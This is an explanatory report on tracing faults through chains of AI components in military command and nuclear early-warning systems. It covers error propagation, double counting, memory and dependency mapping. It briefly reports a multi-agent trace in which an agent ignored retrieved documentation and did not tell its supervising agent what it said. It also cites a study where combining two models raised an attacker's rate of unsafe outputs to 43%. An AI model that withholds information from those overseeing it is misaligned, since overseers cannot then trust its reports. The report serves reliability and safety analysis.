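# Diagnosing malfunctions in military command networks that contain several AI systems

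## Command networks, nuclear early warning and the AI now in them

Command and control, or C2, is the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces and learn what is happening. It includes headquarters, radio links, the rules about who may order what, and the officers on shift. Reports travel up from sensors and units in the field, and orders travel down. People used to do nearly all the work of reading and comparing the reports, discarding some, and writing a summary for the commander.

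AI now does part of that work, sometimes with several systems in sequence. One model detects an object in a satellite image, another combines the detection with other reports, and a third writes up the result in prose. If the prose is wrong, the model that wrote it may have worked correctly on bad input. Each sensor, model, database, link or tool in such a network is a component. Failure attribution is researchers' term for finding which component caused a failure and at which step. In a military network, that search may have to finish within minutes, while officers decide whether a missile warning is real, or it may run for months during an inquiry.

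### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control (NC2), though many writers use the terms interchangeably. In US doctrine, NC2 is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 is the means by which that authority reaches the forces. An AI model that filters radar returns is therefore part of NC3, while one that recommended a strike would be involved in NC2.

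NC3 also has to meet a demand that ordinary C2 does not face in the same form. *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays, 2026), describes it as the "always/never" rule, under which the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work without that order. A missed attack and a false alarm are therefore both intolerable, and reducing the risk of one can increase the risk of the other.

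US NC3 comprises more than 200 systems by some estimates. Most of them also serve conventional forces, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Specialists call this overlap entanglement. Because of it, software bought for conventional war can end up handling information that matters in a nuclear crisis.

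### From the sensor to the president

Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects and assesses a possible missile attack. The United States uses infrared satellites to watch for the heat of rocket exhaust, and Hays expects the current generation, the Space-Based Infrared System, to give the first indication of a ballistic missile attack. Ground radars, such as the one at Clear in Alaska, then pick up the missiles in flight.

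US practice calls for agreement between independent kinds of sensor, a requirement known as dual phenomenology. Sunlight reflected off a cloud might cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite, but it should not produce a radar track. Hays notes that the satellite warning alone might still be enough to wake the president before a second kind of sensor confirms it.

Human operators interpret the sensor data, much of which goes to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters in Colorado. If the signs look serious, officers begin a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. Participants first assess the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows, where they confirm the details and coordinate a response. The calls link the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs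 of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces. If the president decides to use nuclear weapons, he proves his identity with codes on a card and selects from prepared options. The command centre then sends the order to the forces as short encrypted messages.

Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles at only minutes. The president gets what remains after detection and assessment, which TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) puts at tens of minutes at best, and possibly far less. The president does not have to act within that time, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations or only once the attack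 was over. But some options are lost while the president waits, which makes it hard to postpone a decision on a doubtful warning.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an underlying cause, such as a damaged detector, a mislabelled image in a training set or a wrong value in a configuration file. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, such as an entry in memory for a missile that does not exist. A failure is the wrong result that users receive, for example an alert about that missile on an officer's screen.

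A fault, an error and a failure need not occur together. A fault can go unnoticed for years if nothing triggers it, and an operator can catch an error before it does harm. Errors can also propagate from one component to the next, so the eventual failure may appear far from the fault. The officer who sees the failure has to reason back to the fault.

### AI inside NC3

Nuclear warning systems have used automation from the start. Hays traces it to SAGE, an American air defence network of the 1950s in which large computers turned radar data into aircraft tracks. Later ballistic missile radars filtered clutter out of their own returns, and by the 1970s US satellites were matching infrared signatures automatically.

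Whether this counts as AI depends on the definition. Mishra and Reiner (2025) count it in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. They say early-warning systems rely on rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. A rule-based program follows instructions that people wrote. The same input gives the same output, and an engineer can look up the rule that produced it. A machine-learning program instead extracts patterns from examples, and a large neural network may contain no readable rule to look up.

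There is less public evidence of newer techniques close to the warning mission. NORAD's Pathfinder tool performs fusion, which means combining reports from several sources into one picture. Mishra and Reiner report that it draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors whose data was previously kept in separate systems. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still describes the software's benefits conditionally, so the account is better evidence that it was being developed than that it was in use.

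Military officials have been fairly open about how they want to use AI in nuclear command. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions and saw opportunities to build it into the architecture of nuclear systems. At a symposium covered by TWZ the same year, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. He gave the example of software that would find the fastest and safest route for an order when an enemy had compromised some communications channels. A Space Force colonel on the same panel suggested using AI for predictive maintenance and cybersecurity. All three said that a human would keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

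These statements seem to conflict with Shanahan's statement in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision-making procedures. Later evidence supports Shanahan on the decision-making procedures. Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3. At STRATCOM's annual symposium, Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, listed NC3 and the integration of AI as separate items among the Pentagon's modernisation tasks, Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

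For NC3 systems more broadly, the claim looks too strong. Cotton's testimony and Neuman's remarks are evidence of intent, and both came before Shanahan's article. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp later told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, but that progress continued, for example with AI in the cybersecurity of NC3. Shanahan's own definition of NC3 includes equipment and communications, so AI that protects those networks is AI inside NC3, even if it has no role in launch decisions.

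Saltini and colleagues go further and say it is highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has already begun. Part of their evidence is that US nuclear agencies and weapons laboratories are testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That work concerns laboratory research and the assessment of nuclear risks, not the operation of warning centres. Their inference seems reasonable for the nuclear enterprise as a whole but rather weak for early warning.

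The details of the laboratory work are classified, and Hays notes that the directives under which the Pentagon certifies NC3 systems are too. Certification is the formal process meant to establish that a system will behave exactly as intended, even under attack. Outsiders therefore cannot check what standard a learned model would have to meet before entering the warning chain, or whether one has already entered it.

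### AI in the systems that feed it

The evidence is much better for the intelligence and conventional systems around NC3. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and runs on Palantir software, helps staff analyse intelligence and identify targets. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon has used AI in recent operations, most notably for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

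Missile warning and missile defence are moving the same way. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for software to fuse video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) requires data to be displayed within five seconds of arrival, with a goal of two seconds. It also asks for both a visual display for human operators and a direct machine-to-machine feed that can drive automated C2 workflows. A false detection sent through that feed could go straight to another program.

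The same solicitation requires confidence scores, transparent reasoning and data provenance (a record of where each piece of information came from). Those requirements suggest that the buyers have thought about how to trace a bad result. Because the solicitation is a request for proposals, it is evidence of what the buyers intend, not of a fielded tool, and it does not mention NC3. There are many similar efforts. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes two partnerships between defence contractors and AI firms for missile defence, and Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, says that missile-defence tracking and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to counter newer threats.

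Shanahan's most persuasive argument is that AI in neighbouring systems will shape nuclear decisions indirectly, and that the people making those decisions may not know it. For example, an intelligence assessment drafted with the help of a language model can affect how a warning officer interprets an ambiguous heat signature. Shanahan called this indirect integration "all but certain", and the systems fielded and sought since then support that prediction.

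Today's warning system relies mainly on infrared satellites that the Pentagon has certified. Hays warns that large constellations of cheaper satellites, commercial services and AI tools are arriving before anyone has worked out how to certify them, and that some may contribute to NC3 without certification. Hays asks, without answering, how officers should weigh uncertified data against a report from a certified satellite.

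### Agents in battle management

Further from the nuclear mission, the Pentagon has begun to build systems that use agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as databases and search, and often a memory of what it has already done. On June 25, 2026, the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, launched a project called Agent Network. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the technology.

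MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the network will first be used for decision-making and predictive targeting, and that the longer-term aim is to replace each unit's separate tools with a common network of agents. The department states that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own and that commanders make every decision. It promises testing and oversight throughout development and fielding, which implies that much of the network was not yet built when it was announced. STRATCOM is not among the named partners, and the announcement gives the network no nuclear role.

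Agent Network matters to nuclear warning mainly because it indicates how military staffs will soon handle information in general. It also shows how hard it will be to track what the software does. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network describes offices across the department enthusiastically building their own agents, and calls following every agent's performance a major challenge. The article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Anyone trying to find which agent introduced a mistake will depend on record-keeping that someone set up beforehand.

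### Russia and China

Nearly all of this evidence is American. Saltini and colleagues briefly compare other nuclear states, but they cover architecture more than AI. Russia, like the United States, runs a Cold War network that links hundreds of nodes on the ground, in the air and in space under a single decision-maker. It must modernise that network without switching it off. China's NC3 is simpler and has less old hardware, so China can install modern technology faster. That makes it easier for China to add AI to its warning systems, but it is not evidence that China has done so.

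Shanahan's September 2025 statement covered every nuclear state, although it is based mostly on American doctrine and systems. Shanahan adds that the line between nuclear and non-nuclear systems is even blurrier in some other nuclear states, which are unnamed in the article. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, but both countries can still use AI in warning and intelligence under that commitment.

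### An invented warning chain

The invented six-link chain below illustrates the problem. It represents no real system, although most of its links have some counterpart among the tools and plans described above.

1. A satellite sensor measures infrared brightness over a wide region and sends the data to the ground.
2. A detection model, trained on past launches, marks any patch of heat that resembles a rocket plume and attaches a score to it.
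3. A fusion model combines the detection with radar tracks and intelligence reports. Its output is a single estimate of what is flying, from where and towards what, with a level of confidence.
4. A language model turns that estimate into a written summary of a few sentences.
5. An options tool takes the summary and the estimate and lists possible responses, with the time left for each.
6. A duty officer reads the summary and the options and decides whether to call a threat conference.

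If each of the four software links took five seconds, the most the Defense Innovation Unit would allow its own tool, the officer would have everything on screen 20 seconds after the satellite data reached the ground.

Suppose the officer reads that two missiles are heading for the United States and that independent sources confirm the launch, but nobody has launched anything. The sensor may have caught a reflection. The detection model may have mistaken a fire at a gas field for a plume because its training data included few such fires. The fusion model may have counted one report twice, or the language model may have written "confirm" where the estimate gave only a possibility. The options tool, working correctly, has produced a list of responses that would be sensible if the attack were real. Any one of these faults could produce the same sentence, so the officer, who has only minutes to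 judge it, cannot tell from the sentence alone which component failed.

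## How the origin of a fault gets lost between AI components

The officer at the end of the example chain sees a summary and a list of options, but not how the chain produced them. Each component passes on its result and drops most of what an investigator would need, such as how close it came to a different result or where an input came from.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes four pathways by which a group of agents can behave differently from what tests of the individual agents would suggest. In propagation, an error looks more authoritative each time another agent passes it on. In joint inconsistency, outputs that are valid individually contradict each other when combined. Intra-system emergence is behaviour that nobody can trace to a specific component. Configuration is the effect of how the components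 are connected, which can matter as much as the components themselves. Richard and colleagues drew these pathways from published research, ran no experiments, and caution that findings from civilian agents remain untested in military command and control. Double counting, retained memory and compensation can also hide a fault, and versions of all three occur in ordinary software.

### What failed agent runs look like

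Most of the direct evidence comes from civilian systems. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied teams of language-model agents that did tasks such as writing programs, solving maths problems and operating apps. The teams were built on seven open-source frameworks. Annotators read over 150 traces, which are ordered records of the inputs, outputs and actions in a single run. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The annotators labelled each problem and revised the labels until they found no new kinds of problem in further traces.

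Three annotators then applied the labels separately to the same five traces. They agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After they rewrote the definitions, agreement rose to 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of traces.

The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories. In a first collection of just over 200 traces, 42% of failures came from the system's specification or design, 37% from misalignment between agents and 21% from inadequate checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the expanded collection has 1,642 traces. The first teams ran on models such as GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current system would fail, let alone a military one.

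Cemri and colleagues report that different causes can produce the same surface behaviour. An agent may act without a piece of information because another agent withheld it, because the first agent ignored it, or because it dropped out of an overlong conversation history. In one trace, a supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had retrieved documentation showing that the username was a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and did not tell the supervisor what the documentation said. The supervisor received only a message that the credentials were wrong. An engineer who started from that message would probably suspect the password.

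Investigators also cannot rely on an alarm to signal every failure. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any hard error signal.

### Propagation

Suppose the detection model in the example chain finds a patch of heat that fits a rocket plume slightly better than a gas fire. It sends the label "plume" with a score of 0.55. The fusion model accepts any detection above 0.5, combines this one with a vague intelligence report, and sends "probable launch". The language model drops "probable" and writes that a launch has occurred. The options tool then lists responses to the launch with no sign of the original doubt, even though no single step looks outrageous.

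*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term confidence laundering for cases where a fragile decision is passed on as a well-formed message and later components treat it as more reliable than it was. A component may have compared several possibilities, but the interface accepts only one answer at the handoff, so a near-tie and a confident decision can produce identical messages. A later component can estimate the risk afresh, but it cannot recover the original doubt. The paper mainly states a position, but it includes an experiment in which every model tested became less overconfident when the handoff carried a signal of uncertainty.

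A confidence score shows how uncertain an output is, but not why. From a score of 0.55, the officer could not tell whether the cause was thin cloud, an unfamiliar kind of fire or a damaged detector, and each of these calls for a different check. The confidence scores that the Defense Innovation Unit requires would therefore only partly solve the problem of tracing a fault to its origin, although the data provenance it also requires should help.

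Some experiments on relaying are more reassuring than this theory. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) put a brief containing 12 invented facts through six full rewrites by successive copies of a language model. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, between 61% and 82% survived, depending on the message format. When Zeng swapped in one wrong name partway through chains of the small model, the name survived three further handoffs in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, without noticeably corrupting the facts around it.

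Those models only had to copy their input, whereas nearly every link in the example chain has to transform it, from pixels to a label, from labels to an estimate, and from an estimate to prose. Zeng cites an earlier study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and attributes such collapses to weak models or to stages that transform what they receive. Even accurate copying would preserve an early error.

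Zeng measured whether an error survived, not whether later models gave it more weight. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports one case of the gain in authority that Richard and colleagues describe, though a single case is weak support for a general rule. In that case, a sequence of agents committed to a confident probability because the later stages had not checked that the earlier ones had supplied any substantive evidence.

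A language model passing along a report can turn "may have launched" into "launched", and the result is still a well-formed sentence. Conventional software also passes along wrong values, but a program that copies a number from one field to another cannot make this kind of change.

### Double counting

Agreement between reports is the strongest evidence when the reports are independent. If several reports come from one source and the fusion model treats them as independent, it will overestimate the probability that they are correct. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error.

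The odds of an attack are the probability that one is under way divided by the probability that none is. Suppose that before any report arrives the odds are 1 to 100,000. A report then comes in that is ten times as likely to appear during an attack as without one, which means that it has a likelihood ratio of 10. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds become 10 to 100,000, or 1 to 10,000, which is a probability of about 0.01%.

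Now suppose that the same detection reaches the fusion model by three routes. It arrives directly, through an allied warning centre that uses the same satellite feed, and in an intelligence summary that quotes it. The fusion model multiplies by 10 three times:

1/100,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1/100

The probability is now about 1%, a hundred times too high, although the satellite has recorded nothing new.

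The correct multiplier for an additional report is the probability that the fusion model would receive it given an attack and the earlier reports, divided by the probability that it would receive it given no attack and the same earlier reports. For a pure copy, the two probabilities are equal, so the multiplier is 1. For an independent sensor of the same quality, it is 10. For a second detection model trained on the same images as the first, it would be between 1 and 10. If the second and third reports each had a multiplier of 2, the odds of an attack would be 40 to 100,000, or about 0.04%.

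This fault is hard to see from the outputs, since all three inputs agree and each accurately reports what its sender received. An engineer might test the fusion model by switching off one route. The estimate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, which looks like the normal effect of losing a useful sensor, but it would still be ten times too high. A record of where each report originally came from would expose the mistake. Dual phenomenology also depends on such a record because, although a radar track cannot be a copy of an infrared detection, an intelligence summary in prose may not say which sensor it relied on.

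The arithmetic applies to any program that multiplies evidence this way, with or without AI. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) note in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that a system based on Bayesian inference may give an input more weight simply because it arrives repeatedly.

Agreement between language-model agents can also hide where a fault began. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents with the same base model, training or prompts make correlated errors. This is a form of common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate components fail from one shared cause. Agreement between such agents is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than designers often assume. Agents that discuss a question can also drift towards the apparent majority, and each one that does so makes that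 majority look larger to the rest. *Risks and Controls* is an analytical framework, so it doesn't estimate how large either effect would be in a warning system.

### Joint inconsistency

Richard and colleagues illustrate joint inconsistency with a planning system that assigns supply, strike and intelligence collection to separate agents. Each agent returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different force positions and timelines. The contradiction does not exist until the coordinating agent merges the plans, so tests of the individual agents cannot find it. Human staffs used to coordinate by talking to one another, which included a check that the new arrangement removes.

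The example chain has a weak point of this kind at the options tool, which takes both the written summary and the estimate behind it. Suppose the fusion model revises its estimate from two missiles to one while the language model is still writing. The options tool then receives a summary describing two missiles and an estimate of one. Both were right when the components produced them. The tool lists responses to two missiles but calculates the time left from the track of one. A review of each component's log would find no error, because the fault is that no rule requires both inputs to come from the same version of the estimate.

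Both examples are hypothetical, and the case for joint inconsistency in C2 so far rests on argument alone. Conventional software has the same timing problem, and engineers use version numbers and transactions to stop a program from combining records from different moments. These methods would fix the options tool but would help the planners less, because an assumption about where a unit will be next Tuesday may never appear as a field in any record.

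### Retained memory

An agent with persistent memory carries conclusions from one run into the next. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a naval system maintains a picture of the surrounding area across changes of watch. It gives the incoming officer its own inferences along with the sensors' observations, without marking which is which. Freezing the memory would preserve the system that testers certified but defeat the purpose of having a memory.

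Suppose that at 02:00 the fusion model in the example chain processes an image of an empty shelter and infers that a mobile missile launcher has moved out. By 08:00 its entry on the launcher reads "launcher deployed", with no link to the image. When the detection model reports a patch of heat nearby, the fusion model uses the entry as supporting evidence. An investigator who examines the 08:00 run will find a reasonable conclusion drawn from a false input. The faulty step happened six hours earlier, in a different run and on another officer's shift. The software did not change in between, so the version history will not help locate the fault.

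Reuse can entrench the mistake. According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents store unverified claims and later use them as premises, and repetition reinforces them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) measures how widely the agents have adopted a false claim, and counts the system as failed once that measure stays above a set threshold for a given number of rounds, which separates a lasting error from a passing one. It uses the term "faithfulness error" for a claim that an agent attributes to a source that does not support it, for example with the words "according to the above logs". Such a claim could mislead an investigator more than an unsourced claim would.

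Short handover notes lose information in a different way. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared a single agent that played eight lives of a game, keeping its full history, with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left a 300-character note for the next. By the end, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four lives. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost in the note, and using stronger models did not eliminate this loss. The notes accumulated guesses about what had ended each life, while rules that took several lives to notice disappeared.

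A warning centre could lose a similar pattern, such as a gas field that flares at the same hour every morning, if each shift passed on only a brief summary. The experiment does not show why the loss occurs, because the chain differs from the single agent in three ways at once: the agent changes, the record is shorter, and each writer has direct experience of only one life. The loss is compatible with Zeng's result, because strong models copy a complete message well but cannot copy what the previous writer left out.

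### Compensation

A later component can correct for an earlier one, so that a fault causes no failure for years. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that shows green when a reading is above 50% and red otherwise, so it flickers when the reading fluctuates slightly around 50%. If the next component responds only to larger changes, a technique called hysteresis, it does not pass the flicker on.

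Suppose that sunlight on high cloud makes the detection model report a plume for a single frame, several times a day. The fusion model discards any detection that lasts fewer than three frames, so no false tracks appear. Engineers then cut the requirement to one frame to save time, and false tracks reach the officer that afternoon. The change log shows the change to the fusion model, and restoring the old setting stops the false tracks, so the fusion model seems to have been at fault. But the fault is in the detection model, and it is still there. A repair that stops the symptoms may only have hidden the fault again.

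If an error starts early and a checking agent at the end misses it, Cemri and colleagues attribute the failure to the early step, because they consider the checker only the last line of defence. By that rule, the fault here belongs to the detection model. An engineer could reasonably disagree, since the three-frame requirement was part of the design and someone removed it.

Conventional engineers routinely compensate for noisy sensors by filtering their output. The evidence for compensation in chains of AI components is weaker. Larwood and colleagues reason from design principles and an invented air traffic control system, and report no measurements. They add that several unstable components in sequence can instead amplify the instability.

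### Interfaces generated at run time

When engineers connect two conventional programs, they agree on a specification for the messages between them. The sender is at fault if a message breaks the specification, and the receiver is at fault if it mishandles a correct message. Richard and colleagues point out that AI agents often have no such specification. The interface between them is text that one agent generates during the run and another interprets.

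In the example chain, suppose the detection model places one possible missile at slightly different positions in successive frames. The resulting estimate contains only one missile, but the language model writes "launch indications at two locations", and the options tool interprets this as two missiles. The wording is ambiguous and the interpretation is hasty, and no existing document would establish which was the fault.

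Fixed message formats give only limited protection against lost facts. In Zeng's tests, when the small model was told to use JSON, a common structured layout for data, 99% of its messages were valid JSON, but only about three quarters of the facts survived six handoffs. A program that checked the layout would therefore have approved nearly all of the damaged messages. A receiving agent could ask what an unclear message means, but some agents proceed on a wrong assumption instead. This accounted for about 12% of failures in the first set of traces that Cemri and colleagues analysed.

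Some agents also choose their own inputs. The naval system in Richard and colleagues' scenario decides which ships and aircraft to query based on the gaps it detects in its picture of the situation. Two runs of the same scenario can therefore use different sources, and an investigator comparing them cannot easily separate the effect of the scenario from the effect of the sources.

This mechanism has the weakest parallel in conventional software, which normally has a specification, even if it is vague or outdated. It more closely resembles human staff work, where officers also exchange ambiguous sentences but can usually recall afterwards what they meant.

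### Behaviour that belongs to the interaction

A network can malfunction even when every component works as designed, because of how the components affect one another. Suppose that after one weak detection, the fusion model lowers the detection model's threshold for that region. This produces more weak detections, which raise the fusion model's estimate, which lowers the threshold again. Both rules are sensible, since a suspicious area warrants a closer look and more detections should raise the estimate. Removing either would break the loop, so the failure can't be attributed to a single component.

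According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), interaction between agents can make a known failure more or less common, or create failures that none of the agents has alone. Neither effect requires language models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites earlier work on hidden feedback loops in machine learning and on accidents among controllers that were all working as designed, an idea central to some modern accident theories. Military command and control (C2) had the problem before agents arrived. In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) described C2 as a mixture of people and technology with emergent behaviour and many unintended consequences. They rejected the assumption that using AI to optimise the parts would make the whole more agile.

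There are some measurements, though not from C2. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time when targeting either of two models individually, but succeeded 43% of the time by combining them. Because the attacker was trying to produce that result, the experiment is little help in estimating how often a harmful combination arises by accident.

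Evidence on configuration is more direct. When Cemri and colleagues added a checking step to ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, its success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points with the same underlying model. Richard and colleagues also cite studies in which the choice of framework affected performance about as much as the choice of model. But they report that seven of ten recent schemes for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so some of the claimed benefits of better coordination may be noise. The same variation can mislead an investigator, who may replace a component and credit the replacement for removing a failure that would not have recurred anyway.

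### Influence from outside the chain

In all these examples the fault began inside the six links, but Shanahan argues that a fault may begin well outside them. Even apparently unrelated tools, such as the image recognition in Project Maven or a language model that helps with mission analysis, can amplify the effect of other inputs on a nuclear decision. When many models are in connected systems, a seemingly minor error could have disproportionate consequences, especially if people miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust machines.

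Suppose an analyst at a regional headquarters uses a language model to summarise intercepted messages, and the summary presents an order for an exercise as an order for an attack. The analyst includes the summary in an intelligence report under their own name, and the report goes to the fusion model. An investigator who traces the warning back through the fusion model will find a report signed by a person and may well stop there.

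Shanahan gives no documented case of such a cascade in a nuclear system, and says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis. The argument is based on how closely the systems are connected. It is still persuasive, because civilian tests show that errors persist when they are relayed, and because most US NC3 systems also serve conventional forces.

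Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. In this example, a disclosure label would give the investigator a reason to look past the analyst's signature, but it would not show which sentences came from the model, or whether the same intercepts had already reached the fusion model by another route.

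## Mapping dependencies and shared causes of failure

An investigator can look past the analyst's signature only if someone has already recorded that the analyst's reports feed the fusion model. The first practical task is to make this record, which engineers call a dependency map, before anything goes wrong. The map lists the components, with an arrow from each one to everything that relies on it.

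A first map of the example chain takes a few minutes to draw, because it only has to show the six links in order. That is enough to follow an error downstream, but it leaves out what the components need to run, such as power, a network, a clock and a supplier who sends updates. Two components at opposite ends of the map may depend on the same one of these, so a single fault can affect both without passing along any link shown on the map.

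### How much there is to map

The number of systems in US NC3 is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, estimated 204. Eight months later, its *Defense Primer* (2026) estimated 250. The Pentagon is unlikely to have fielded 46 new systems in that time, so the increase probably reflects a different way of counting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO* cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as saying that the Air Force has 70% of the systems. If that share still holds, the Air Force has well over 100 systems on either count.

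In 2015 a review called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems "fractured and ill-defined" and found that responsibility for them was scattered among the owners of individual weapons. The Air Force responded by grouping its own NC3 systems into a single formal weapon system, with one office to integrate it. Malone reports in *AFNWC's NC3 Integration Directorate celebrates 10-year anniversary* that the office has grown from eight people to 600. Among other things, it has defined the system's boundaries and its internal and external dependencies, recorded a baseline configuration and built "a partial digital model". This is the Air Force's own anniversary account, so it probably presents the work favorably, yet it describes the model as only partial after ten years.

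The map also has to extend beyond NC3 because nuclear command systems are entangled with conventional forces. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the radars that warn of a missile attack also serve missile defence. An engineer who changes a radar's software to help an interceptor could therefore alter what a warning centre receives. Saltini and colleagues add that separate organisations with different priorities develop the nuclear and conventional parts, which makes it less likely that any one office sees the whole. Smaller networks are easier to map but can be more fragile. India and Pakistan concentrate their command hubs near their political centres, which Saltini and colleagues say raises concerns about single points of failure.

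AI makes the map's outer boundary harder to set. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop where experts worried that entanglement would lead people to use a model's output in ways nobody had intended. One workable rule is to trace each input back to a physical measurement or to a named person who observed something. For the intelligence report in the example chain, that means going back through the analyst and the analyst's language model to the intercepted messages. Some arrows will lead to systems that the mapmakers don't own and can't inspect. Those systems belong on the map too, marked as unknown.

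### What a diagram can miss

Shared data is the most familiar hidden dependency. Besides causing double counting, it can lead two models to make the same mistake even if they never exchange a message. For example, if both were trained on the same archive of launches, and the archive contains few gas fires, both may mistake a gas fire for a launch.

Shared base models are harder to see. Companies often adapt one general-purpose model for many tasks, so the summary writer and the options tool in the example chain could come from different contractors and still use the same base model. If that model tends to interpret "launch indications at two locations" as two missiles, the options tool will not catch the summary writer's mistake. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes a similar problem in 1961, when orbiting satellites and their fragments set off false alarms at two American warning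 radars, one in Greenland and one in Alaska, until engineers modified both sites that July. Both stations used the same type of scanning radar and produced the same error, although they watched different parts of the sky.

Components with unrelated designs can still depend on the same supplier. Two contractors may rent computing from the same data centre, and an outage or a legal dispute there would affect both. The names on the contracts will not show this, so the map has to include the suppliers' suppliers.

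Clocks are easy to overlook because they rarely fail. Many networks take their time from GPS satellites. Suppose two radars use GPS time, and the signal is two seconds wrong. A satellite in low orbit travels about 15 kilometres in two seconds, so both radars would report an ordinary satellite about 15 kilometres from the position predicted by the catalogue of known objects. The warning centre would then receive matching reports from two radars of an object that matched nothing in the catalogue.

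Software updates can make many machines fail at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines and hospitals that had little else in common. An update to an AI model may change how the model classifies borderline cases without causing a crash. The map therefore needs a version number and installation date for every component.

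Shared causes of failure are easier to find if the mapmakers also list the dependencies in reverse, writing down for each clock, supplier, base model and cable every component that would stop or go wrong without it. Any entry that lists two supposedly independent sensors needs attention.

### The lost lines of November 1961

The best-documented case involves communication routes. In 1961 Strategic Air Command (SAC) controlled the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles from an underground headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska. Its radar warning of a missile attack came from the two stations described in Ray's history, Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska. Each station had two separate routes to NORAD in Colorado Springs. One route from Thule used a submarine cable to Newfoundland and then microwave relays through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other used radio signals bounced off the lower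 atmosphere to Baffin Island and Labrador, then commercial lines to Colorado.

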